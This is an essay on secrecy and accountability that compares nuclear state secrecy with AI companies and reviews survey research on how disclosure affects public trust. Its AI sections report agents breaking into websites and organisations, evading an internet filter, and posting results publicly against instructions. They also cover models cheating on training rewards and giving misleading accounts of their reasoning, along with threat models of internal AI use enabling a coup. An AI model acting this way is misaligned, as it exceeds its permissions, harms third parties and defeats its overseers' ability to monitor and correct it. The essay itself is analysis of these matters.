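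Liability can have the same double effect. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that companies whose models caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability, and he did not think fears about AI were a reason for regulation. The threat of a lawsuit may well make a company more careful, but it may also discourage staff from writing down their worries, since a court could later read them. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Fear of lawsuits also helped to keep the American radiation experiments secret. But the government could also invoke military secrets in court, as it did over the A-12, while a company can only ask a judge to keep particular documents sealed.

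### What a company can do to people who talk

A company cannot classify information or send anyone to prison, but it can dismiss employees, sue them, and use financial incentives to discourage disclosure. It can also ask prosecutors to act, since stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to say that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to the shares and that the company had never carried it out. Later that month OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the promise.

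In one respect these agreements went further than nuclear classification. A physicist who leaves Los Alamos may not reveal a bomb design but may call the laboratory's managers reckless. OpenAI's terms covered criticism, even when it was based on public facts, so the need to prevent theft or misuse could not justify them. The agreements were also a deep secret, meaning that outsiders did not know they existed, so a legislator could have taken the small number of complaints from former employees as a sign that little was wrong.

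By 2026 some insiders were speaking openly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, contradicting the industry's more reassuring statements. Unlike Vanunu, both men gave opinions about danger and did not reveal how anything worked. Coxon also wrote that many executives speak more moderately to the press than in private. If so, the public does not hear some of what company leaders believe, even though the companies have no formal rule to hide it.

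Companies also lack a nuclear state's strategic reason for ambiguity. A company gains nothing by threatening to use a dangerous model, so the credibility paradox does not apply to it. It can publish the conditions under which it would stop training or switch off a model, and the policy will still work. At worst, a competitor learns when the company might pause. The company's position would change if a government came to depend on its models for deterrence, because the state's reasons for secrecy would then apply to the company too.

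### Whether power could grow unseen

The best-known case for worrying about companies' internal use of AI is a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reason roughly as follows:

1. A company's staff get its best model before anyone else, perhaps with weaker safeguards than a public version would have and with more access to the company's systems.
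2. The company uses the model for AI research, because skilled researchers are its scarcest and most valuable resource.
3. The research produces a better model, which takes over the work and helps to produce the next one.
4. As its lead grows, the company has more reason to keep its best models from rivals, and so from the public too.
5. Outsiders no longer know what the models can do, and the company may gain economic and political power that nobody is checking.
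6. If the company has no internal checks either, a small group or even one person could use the models to stage a coup.

Stix and colleagues also warn that a model with hidden aims of its own might do the research and shape its successors. They acknowledge that when they wrote in April 2025, no public evidence showed whether companies were using internal models with poor safeguards or with good ones. This uncertainty is part of their complaint, since a regulator cannot assess a practice that only the company can observe. But it also means that their report describes what secrecy would allow without showing that any company has done it.

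Some of the steps have since become easier to believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both presented mathematical results from models they had not released, so there is a gap between internal and public models, which outsiders know about partly because the companies chose to show it.

The fifth step conflates hiding a model's capabilities with hiding economic or political power. A company can conceal what a model can do, at least for some months. Power is much harder to hide, because somebody has to receive the money, sign the contracts or obey the orders. A frontier company also needs large data centres and a great deal of outside money. Even the Manhattan Project could not hide its size from Congress for the whole war. The claim that a company could become as powerful as a state without anybody noticing therefore seems exaggerated. The sixth step is more speculative still, since coups have usually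 needed cooperative soldiers and officials. A model that could replace them might change that, but it would have to be far more capable than anything Apollo Research had evidence of.

Secrecy can damage accountability even if no coup follows, and this weaker claim is enough to concern a legislature. If the companies' best models are much more capable than their public ones, legislators will write laws for technology that the companies have already surpassed. They will also judge the companies' requests for electricity, contracts or legal exemptions without knowing what the companies intend to do with them.

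Apollo Research's summary of the report also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and firms that develop reactors, new chemicals or experimental aircraft, have to follow safety rules before they sell anything, and sometimes even if they never do. The comparison weakens the case for treating an unreleased model as a company's private business. Regulators in those industries ask whether an activity can hurt outsiders, and internal testing of AI already has, when agents attacked Hugging Face.

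### Courts, competitors and safety reports

Defenders of the companies can point out that the companies publish a good deal about safety and answer to courts, competitors and customers, none of which could restrain a nuclear state.

Courts are a check on companies, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that they can also protect a company from the government. But judges act only when somebody brings a case, so courts can do little while the victims do not know what happened.

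Competition limits how long any company can keep a lead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook a Google model at the top of one ranking in November, and no company seems to be getting far ahead in the market. However, such rankings compare models that outsiders can test, and Apollo's argument concerns models they cannot test. Rivals also do not compete to disclose bad news, because customers can compare models' prices and speed but not the accidents that their makers have kept quiet.

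The evidence on how much companies publish is mixed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

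The fall in the average score overstates how much more secretive companies became. According to the research centre's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several of the tests harder that year and scored four companies for the first time, all of them below the average. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

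Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a conspicuously bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. IBM's score shows that a developer can reveal far more, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and probably has less to lose from showing rivals how it works. Companies tended to publish tests of what their models could do and what risks they posed, but they said less about how they had run the tests, which makes them hard for others to repeat. The index mostly covers flagship products and their use, so even a perfect score would reveal little about what a company was running internally.

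The non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looked at what happens after models are released, using more than 150 documents on 13 organisations. It found that the leading organisations had made good progress in sharing how people use their models but only moderate progress in reporting incidents, and that the rest of the field had made limited progress in reporting incidents. The public still does not know how common serious incidents are. The report also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information privately to selected recipients. That may help a regulator do its job, but citizens then have to trust the regulator, which is the same problem Sagar raises.

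### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had a model too dangerous to release to the public. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude Mythos Preview had exposed thousands of flaws in common software for which no fixes existed. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. The Blaze lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the non-profit Linux Foundation among them.

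This secrecy was fairly easy to defend. Anthropic disclosed that the model existed, what harm it feared and who would get access, much as the biosecurity board had done with the bird flu papers. Anyone who disagreed with the secrecy could therefore argue against it. Publishing the flaws at once would have helped attackers, and most users cannot repair an operating system.

The choice of recipients is more open to criticism. No public body made it, and large technology companies benefited from it. A hospital or small foreign bank that ran its own software had to hope that a recipient would find the flaws that affected it. Including the Linux Foundation helped, because much of the world's software contains free code that nobody is paid to maintain.

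Outsiders also had to take much of the danger on trust, and a company that calls its product too powerful to sell is advertising it. OpenAI had given a similar warning in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. It released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI may simply have been cautious about something new, but the episode made later warnings easier to dismiss, including better-founded ones. In Anthropic's case, the software makers who were told about the flaws could at least check whether they were real.

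Restricted release has since become a regular practice. In November 2026 OpenAI limited a model for cybersecurity work to vetted users, PYMNTS reports.

### Whether delay leaves society less prepared

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that delaying a model's public release may do more harm than good. Its main concern is that an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, might take over. In this scenario, a company uses one model to build the next, and the first model's aims shape those of its successor. By the time anybody considers releasing the successor, it may be too late to correct those aims. Delaying the release doesn't prevent this, and the company keeps using the model internally in the meantime.

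Delaying public release also widens the gap between the models insiders have and those everyone else has seen. Outside researchers cannot study the newest models, businesses and officials cannot use them to defend themselves, and voters underestimate how fast the technology is moving. When a much better model finally appears, society has to adjust in one large step instead of several small ones. The author therefore recommends that companies not delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

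The essay acknowledges that holding back a model probably does reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists in the short term. A public release also lets competitors train their own models on the released model's answers, which could speed up the race. The author considers this perhaps the greatest drawback of release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits are still larger.

Much of the argument depends on how the public learns about AI. A company could publish a withheld model's test results, which would let legislators prepare without giving criminals access to the model. The objection is that giving a model to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits, because people come to understand AI properly by using it. That seems right about the general public, since a report on a model's hacking skills is less vivid than seeing it find a flaw in one's own software. It seems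 less true of regulators, who mainly need to know what a model can do and has already done.

Anthropic accepts part of the reasoning. Its spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous should therefore have to disclose how it is using the model internally. If it is using the model to build a stronger one, the public still faces the risks of that work, even though the model hasn't been released.

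### Models that might never come out

That remark was a response to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on 24 November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

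The sources gave two main technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which may include bypassing safeguards. Researchers had also relied on checking models' written step-by-step reasoning for dangerous plans, but the most advanced models were showing less of this reasoning and sometimes gave a misleading account of it. If that is correct, overseers could lack the facts even without secrecy, because an inspector with full access to a company might still be unable to tell what a model was doing.

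Because the report relies on a leak, readers cannot question its sources or tell how many employees share their view, and alarmed employees are more likely than others to call a reporter. But public statements support parts of it. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) notes that six days earlier OpenAI had said it was holding back models that needed more time, including one called GPT-6.1 Astra, and was demanding stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its best models.

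Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Profit could also give a company a reason to release a model, since withholding it means giving up the revenue from selling it. The company might make up the loss by using the model to develop its own products or scientific results, which some of Mills's sources saw as a solution. The public would then receive the results without having access to the technology behind them, and would lose the checks that come with release, such as scrutiny by outside users and the safety reports that some laws require at that point.

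Politicians reacted within hours. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Like Engel in 1945, he now knew that something was being kept from him and could start asking for it. The same article reports that, that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time. The timing does not show that the report caused the fall, but an executive deciding how much to reveal next time may well assume it did.

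### How long the incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

The best evidence about how companies handle bad news comes from cases in which their models harmed or intruded on someone else. Four such cases from 2026 have usable dates.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that on 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model, while looking for answers during a test, gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address. The public learned of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at a press conference in New York on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence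 that the model had seen patient records.

The attack on Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. In a smaller case on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reported it within five days, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*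 (2026).

| Incident | Date | When others learned of it | Delay | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Tests from April | Public: 30 July | Up to about four months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model enters Medicare website | 18 June | Government: 10 September; public: 23 September | 84 days; 97 days | OpenAI to the government; the prime minister to the public |
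| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Public: 16 July | Five days from the start | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter | 20 September | Public: by 25 September | Up to five days | OpenAI |

Secrecy does not explain all of the delays, because a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents given to parliament, dates OpenAI's first record of the Medicare access to no later than 12 August, so roughly 55 of the 84 days passed before the company knew and at least 29 passed after. (The total is 83 days in Australian time, where the access fell on 19 June.) OpenAI was not responsible for the further 13 days between its email and the prime minister's announcement.

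Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the Australian committee a familiar explanation for the company's part of the delay, saying it had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". Waiting a day or two for the facts is reasonable, but waiting four weeks mainly protects the company, since the owner of a breached website could have spent that time checking its own records.

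The other rows are more favourable to the companies. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches itself, and OpenAI reported the September incident quickly although it had done little apparent harm. By comparison, Britain's Parliament waited about five years to hear of Chevaline. OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to Infobae. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes further reports in which both companies admitted smaller lapses. In one, an OpenAI model spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite instructions to use an internal channel.

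Four cases cannot show that companies are more honest than governments, or that they are becoming quicker to disclose, because these are only the cases that somebody found and chose to reveal. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and the Australian government is investigating why its own systems missed it. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and it was still reviewing tests going back to November 2025. For most of those organisations, the public does not know when the intrusion happened or how long OpenAI had known about it. A fair comparison would measure the delay from the day a company first noticed each intrusion, a date held in its own logs.

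## What secrecy and disclosure do to public trust

Critics of secrecy often say that it destroys public trust and that openness restores it. A company that reports an accident early may hope to gain trust by being honest, while an official who hides one may think the truth would do more damage than silence. Researchers can test these claims because they concern perceived legitimacy, not the right to rule.

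Researchers usually use survey experiments to study how secrecy affects public trust. They randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different account of the same event, and compare their answers. For example, a government might tell the public what it is doing in one account but not in the other. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers is probably due to the accounts rather than to differences between the people in each group.

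The results depend on whether participants know that a government is keeping something from them now, find out that it did so earlier, or hear bad news that the government volunteers. Anyone who claims that "secrecy reduces trust" should specify which of these the evidence concerns.

### The appeal of a secret

People tend to think better of information when it is labeled secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, they judged documents from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when told they were secret.

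In *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, a New York Times article about their own experiments, researchers reported that people thought national security decisions wiser when the same information behind them was labelled secret. One experiment used two real policy papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers said the government had already released both papers. They published the article after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and warned that people "inflate the value" of secret information.

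This heuristic, or rule of thumb, has some basis, since intelligence agencies do sometimes know things that newspapers don't. But it supports Wellerstein's warning that secrecy can earn undeserved trust. It is also a concern for closed briefings, where a legislator might accept a weak argument after rejecting the same argument in a newspaper. The experiments did not test legislators, however, and they may have learned to be more suspicious.

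Officials can also benefit by revealing part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on what happens when unnamed officials talk about a secret policy. It argues that such hints can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. If so, a government that decides which secrets reach the press can gain public support without letting anyone check its claims.

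This doesn't mean that people like secrecy. Someone may believe that a secret file is more accurate than a public one and still resent not being allowed to read it.

### Whether the public punishes secrecy or failure

Opinion polls suggest that Americans dislike covert action, meaning operations abroad that their government intends never to acknowledge. In a January 2012 poll, 1,000 adults were asked how far the United States should go to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. More people chose open military action than covert action, but the poll does not show that they objected to the secrecy. They may have expected covert action to fail or to involve dirty methods.

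Rachel Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, tried to separate these reasons. In November 2018 she ran three experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults. Each participant read two short stories about foreign crises, one involving a brutal dictator and the other a civil war that might spread. In each story the United States helped the rebels or sent a small military force. The government told the American public about the operation in one story and kept it completely secret in the other.

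Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). They then learned whether the operation had succeeded a year later and gave a second rating. The table shows how many points secrecy and success added or took away.

| Experiment | What participants read about the secret operation | Effect of secrecy before the outcome | Effect of secrecy after the outcome | Effect of success |
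|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government kept it secret | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2 | The same, and some also read that over 80 per cent of the public opposed intervening | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3 | The government kept it secret although military experts agreed that this would not affect the outcome | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Before they knew the outcome, participants in the first experiment rated the open operation about 4.2 on average, just above the neutral 4, and the secret one about 3.6. Secrecy thus turned mild approval into mild disapproval. Secrecy mattered much less once participants knew the outcome. Her estimates imply an average of about 4.2 for a secret success and 3.2 for an open failure. She concludes that the public has only a weak preference for transparency and cares much more about results.

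Asking people twice might have made them focus on whatever they had just learned, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 adults who got all the information at once and gave a single rating. The effect of secrecy was even smaller in this version.

Secrecy did the most damage in the third experiment, where it served no purpose, so participants apparently did distinguish between a secret with a reason and one without. Even there, success mattered about twice as much as secrecy. The second experiment is more discouraging for supporters of democracy. People approved less of an intervention that most of the public opposed, but there was no sign that hiding such an intervention bothered them more than hiding any other.

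Myrick's later study, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (2023), gives a different impression. Participants read various official reasons for negotiating in secret. They generally disliked the secrecy, but found it more acceptable if it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable if the government was trying to avoid criticism at home. The two studies may be compatible, because participants in the negotiation experiment were told the government's motive, while those in the covert action experiment learned that the public was opposed but not that the government was hiding from that opposition.

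These results weaken the claim that voters will punish any secret they discover. Secrecy may still harm accountability, because voters can judge a secret operation by its outcome only if they learn the outcome. Myrick told her participants whether the operation had worked. A real government can avoid that judgement by hiding a failure, so it has a reason to publicise its secret successes and conceal its failures. Voters cannot tell whether nuclear deterrence has worked, so they cannot sensibly excuse the secrecy around it by pointing to its results.

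### What a real exposure adds

Myrick's participants learned about the secrecy from one neutral sentence. In a real exposure, people may also learn that officials lied, that somebody was hurt, or that the government harmed its own citizens, as Americans did with the radiation experiments. Reporters then cover the story for months. A small effect in a questionnaire therefore doesn't rule out a large one in a scandal.

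Polls taken before and after a real exposure capture some of this, but they are harder to interpret. Americans learned from Snowden's disclosures that the National Security Agency was collecting data on their telephone calls and, at the same time, that it had hidden this from them, so either the surveillance or the secrecy could explain a fall in trust. To separate the two effects, pollsters would need a comparison with people who learned of an equally intrusive programme that the government had announced, and no such comparison is available.

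Myrick expects people to criticise secrecy in a president they oppose and excuse it in one they support, though she did not test this. A poll from the summer of 2020, while Donald Trump was president, is consistent with her expectation. The Strauss Center's *ISP Releases Survey on Public Attitudes on US Intelligence for 2020* reports that 23 per cent of Republicans, but only 9 per cent of Democrats, held the president responsible for keeping the intelligence agencies within the law. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to name Congress, by 27 per cent to 11. How trust changes after an exposure may therefore depend partly on who is in office at the time.

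### Whether openness raises trust

Researchers have found that openness does little to raise trust in a government, roughly as one might expect if secrecy does little to lower it. *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three similar experiments with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Some students looked at a website with information about a government policy, and a control group saw no website. Both groups then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

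In the first experiment, students received full information about how officials had reached a decision. Koreans who read it rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than the control group did, but the Dutch ratings did not change significantly. In the second, a balanced account of a policy's good and bad sides lowered the Korean ratings by 0.4 points and again had no clear effect on the Dutch ones. In the third, students saw the policy's results. Bad results lowered Korean ratings of competence by 1.06 points, and good results did not raise them.

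Dutch students who saw bad results rated the government as less competent than those who saw good results did, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Openness did not significantly change people's views of the government's honesty in either country. This fits poorly with the theory that openness builds trust by showing that a government has nothing to hide.

Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suspect that culture explains the difference between the countries. They suggest that Koreans are more used to hierarchy and may expect more of their rulers, so they are more disappointed when they see those rulers struggle. But the Dutch students read about air pollution and local government, while the Korean students read about identity theft and national government. The researchers reasonably chose subjects that people in each country cared about, but the subject could also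 explain the difference. Each Korean comparison also involved only about 50 students, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Experiments in Sweden suggest that the effect of transparency on trust depends on the policy area. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht studied whether people accept decisions more readily when they can see how officials made them. *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government* (Ripamonti, 2024) describes her results. Information about how officials set priorities in public health care weakened people's trust in the health service. In later experiments, similar information about culture and leisure, and about traffic safety, had no significant effect.

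One possible reason is that setting priorities in health care means refusing treatment to some patients, and an open account of the process makes this hard to ignore. Officials who plan for nuclear war also weigh lives against each other. If the Swedish result also applies to them, publishing their estimates of acceptable losses would reduce trust even if they had done their work carefully. That would explain why they prefer to keep the estimates secret, but it would not justify the secrecy, because deciding which losses are acceptable is a moral choice, and Dahl thought citizens were as entitled as experts to judge such choices.

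Openness has sometimes raised trust. Ripamonti cites Dutch experiments in which people trusted regulators more after learning about their enforcement decisions, and judges more after learning how courts work. But people who read more of the transcript of a Dutch local council's deliberations trusted the council less, possibly because watching politicians bargain is less reassuring than seeing a judge apply a rule.

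### How large the average effect is

Two reviews have tried to combine this evidence. Wang and Guan's *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) pooled 436 results from 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust by 0.13 on average. This is small on either of the scales commonly used for such averages. If 0.13 is a correlation, differences in transparency account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in trust. If it is a standardised difference between groups, the average person who received information trusted the government more than did about 55 per cent of the people who received none. With no effect, that figure would be 50 per cent.

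The effect also varied a good deal around the average. Wang and Guan found a weaker effect when people got the information through computers and when it concerned how officials made decisions. Trust did not rise steadily with the amount of information or with how flattering it was.

Ripamonti found a flaw in many studies of openness and trust. Researchers often ask the same people how open their government is and how much they trust it. A cheerful person may rate both highly and a gloomy person may rate both low, so the answers can correlate even if openness has no effect on trust. Of the 46 studies in his review, 19 had this problem and took no precautions against it. About 90 per cent of those 19 reported that openness raised trust, and none reported that openness lowered it.

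Without them, the evidence that openness raises trust is much weaker. Of the remaining 27 studies, ten found that openness raised trust, six found that it lowered trust, eight had mixed results and three found no effect. Results were similarly divided among the experiments in this group. Wang and Guan's average is too high to the extent that it rests on surveys with the same flaw.

People also react differently to the same information. In an online experiment with 570 participants, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014), in *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, tested how prior knowledge and attitudes affected these reactions. According to Ripamonti, an informative website about air pollution raised trust among people who knew little about the subject and generally distrusted government, but had no effect on those who already knew a lot.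 In an Irish experiment on the pandemic, however, detailed information lowered trust among people who distrusted the government and raised it among those who trusted it. The same disclosure might leave average trust unchanged while widening the gap between these two groups.

### Telling people bad news

Most of these experiments tested what people think after reading information, and that depends heavily on whether the news is good. In Argentina, people who read that their local government had missed its targets trusted it less than people who read that it had met them. In *Compliance with COVID-19 preventive policies and governmental transparency*, Chiang, Tai and Lee (2025) studied 722 Taiwanese college students. They also doubt that openness leads directly to trust, especially when a government is reporting poor performance. But they found that students complied more with pandemic rules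 when the government disclosed more, so openness may be useful even if people think no better of the government.

A government or company that reports its own failure also shows that it was willing to report it. Ripamonti tried to measure the effect of disclosing separately from the effect of what was disclosed. In April 2023 he asked 103 American adults to judge eight imaginary city departments each. He told them how much each department disclosed about its finances, meetings and performance, but not what the information showed. They then estimated what percentage of the time citizens could trust the department to act ethically, to do what was best for the city and to work efficiently.

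Departments that disclosed a lot about their performance scored about 13 percentage points higher on ethics than those that disclosed very little. The difference was about 10 points for disclosure of finances and about 7 for disclosure of meetings. Departments that disclosed more than the law required scored roughly 4 points higher on ethics and on serving the city than those that disclosed only what it required, but no higher on efficiency. People seem to have taken voluntary disclosure as a sign of good character but not of competence.

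The study was small, and its participants compared departments side by side, which probably made differences in openness more noticeable than they would be in everyday life. Two earlier experiments also produced results contrary to its finding. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) told American adults about their right to request government documents, which had either no effect on trust or a slightly negative one. Ripamonti's explanation is that obeying a disclosure law shows nothing about an agency's own motives. Hearing about the right may also make people wonder what officials would otherwise hide.

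If the difference between voluntary and compulsory disclosure is real, regulators face a small tradeoff. A law that makes companies report incidents gives the public more information, but an honest company may get less credit for reporting. The law is still worthwhile, because without it the public learns only what companies choose to disclose.

Companies and governments often delay bad news because they do not yet have all the facts, as OpenAI said it had done after its model entered an Australian government website. Admitting uncertainty may reduce trust less than they fear. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without an admission of uncertainty. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found none. An incomplete report of a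 break-in is not quite the same as an uncertain scientific estimate, but the result weakens the argument that silence is safer than saying "we don't know yet".

None of these experiments compared an organisation that confessed with one that somebody else caught. An executive deciding whether to report an incident would want that comparison, because staying silent often risks exposure later.

### Dangerous capabilities and AI companies

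Nearly all of this research concerns matters far less dangerous than a nuclear arsenal or a frontier AI model. Publishing a city's air pollution figures does not help an attacker, so the participants had no security reason to prefer secrecy. Myrick's experiments come closer, but the secret was a small foreign operation that was already over. Most of the studies also measured opinions within minutes, whereas trust in a government or company changes over years.

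Knowledge and confidence sometimes go together in the long run. In an American survey reported by Busby, a professor of public affairs, people who knew less about the intelligence agencies, especially younger people, were less likely to think the agencies were effective. Learning about the agencies may have made people more confident in them, or people who already approved of them may have paid more attention.

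Polls on AI show widespread distrust but reveal little about its causes. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cited a recent poll in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that AI was used appropriately. The article was about confidential government testing, but the poll does not show that secrecy caused this distrust, since respondents could have given the same answer because of lost jobs, weak laws or dislike of the president. CBS News did not give the poll's date, sample or exact question.

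A more useful experiment could be based on the incidents of 2026. Participants would read about an AI agent that broke into a public website. Researchers would vary whether the company reported it after five days or 84, whether the company or the victim announced it, and whether anyone suffered harm. They would ask about trust immediately and again some months later. This would separate the loss of trust caused by the accident from the loss caused by hiding it, which a general poll about AI cannot do.

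For now, companies can only guess how secrecy affects public trust in them from research on governments, and the guess could be wrong in either direction. The secrecy heuristic might make a model seem more capable than it is when a company calls it too dangerous to release. Or people might suspect a company's motives more readily than a government's, because the company profits from what it hides.

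### Trust that people would be better off without

The evidence that openness does little to raise trust in officials, and that bad news lowers it, would be a reason to disclose less only if trust were the goal. *Democracy Spot*'s essay *Between too much and too little* argues that trust in government is not good in itself, and that some leaders played down the pandemic so badly that distrusting them was the healthiest response. It adds that the separation of powers is based on distrust, since Montesquieu recommended separating powers to protect against arbitrary control.

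Misplaced trust is especially harmful when the danger is great. People who wrongly believe that a weapons plant is safe will not ask for an inspection or move away. Legislators who wrongly believe that a company has its models under control will not vote for a law to restrain it. In both cases, high poll ratings for the organization keeping the secret would partly reflect the mistaken beliefs that stop people from acting.

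A fall in trust after disclosure may therefore mean that the disclosure has informed people. The Korean students who saw bad results on identity theft had a lower opinion of their government's competence than those who saw nothing. If the results were accurate, that lower opinion was better founded.

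## How outsiders can check what must stay secret

If people should trust the holder of a secret only on good evidence, someone outside has to be able to get that evidence. Publishing everything would often provide it, but some things, such as a warhead design or an unpatched software flaw, are too dangerous to publish. Governments and companies have several ways to let outsiders check a secret without publishing all of it. These differ in who sees what, and in whether those people can act on what they see.

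### Public rules and expiry dates

The mildest check is to publish the rules for keeping secrets without revealing the secrets themselves. The fullest set of such rules is the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2013), known as the Tshwane Principles, which set out what a government may hide. Twenty-two organisations drafted them after consulting more than 500 experts from over 70 countries. The Principles do not bind any state, but they draw on court judgments and existing national practice.

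Under the Principles, a government may withhold only narrow kinds of information, such as current defence plans, weapons technology and intelligence sources. It has to show, not just assert, that disclosure carries a real risk of significant harm and that this risk outweighs the public's interest in knowing. The public should also have a chance to comment on the classification rules before they take effect.

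Every secret should have a date or event on which it ends, and it is good practice to review it at least every five years. Once a secret reaches the maximum period allowed by law, only a different official can extend it, by making a new decision with a new deadline. Restricted Data does not meet this standard because it has no expiry date.

The Principles are stricter about the existence of weapons of mass destruction. A state may keep secret how it makes them, but never that it has or is acquiring them. The Manhattan Project would have failed this test, and so does Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying its nuclear arsenal. Israel could reply that admitting to the weapons might push its neighbours to build their own. The Principles make no exception for this risk, because they treat possession as something citizens are always entitled to know about.

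The Principles also apply to companies that claim to be protecting national security. A defence contractor may withhold information on those grounds only if a public authority confirms the claim. An AI company that supplies the military would therefore need the government's agreement before it withheld a safety report for that reason. However, the Principles cover private firms mainly as security suppliers or when they perform public functions, so most of what such a company does falls outside them.

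Public rules for classification require few resources and reveal nothing to an enemy, but officials still apply them in private. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the US National Archives reports to the president each year on how agencies classify information. Citizens can learn from these reports how the system works in general, but not whether a particular file should be classified. Expiry dates also need staff to enforce them, or files will stay closed for decades, as many American nuclear documents have.

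### How the United States decides which software flaws to keep

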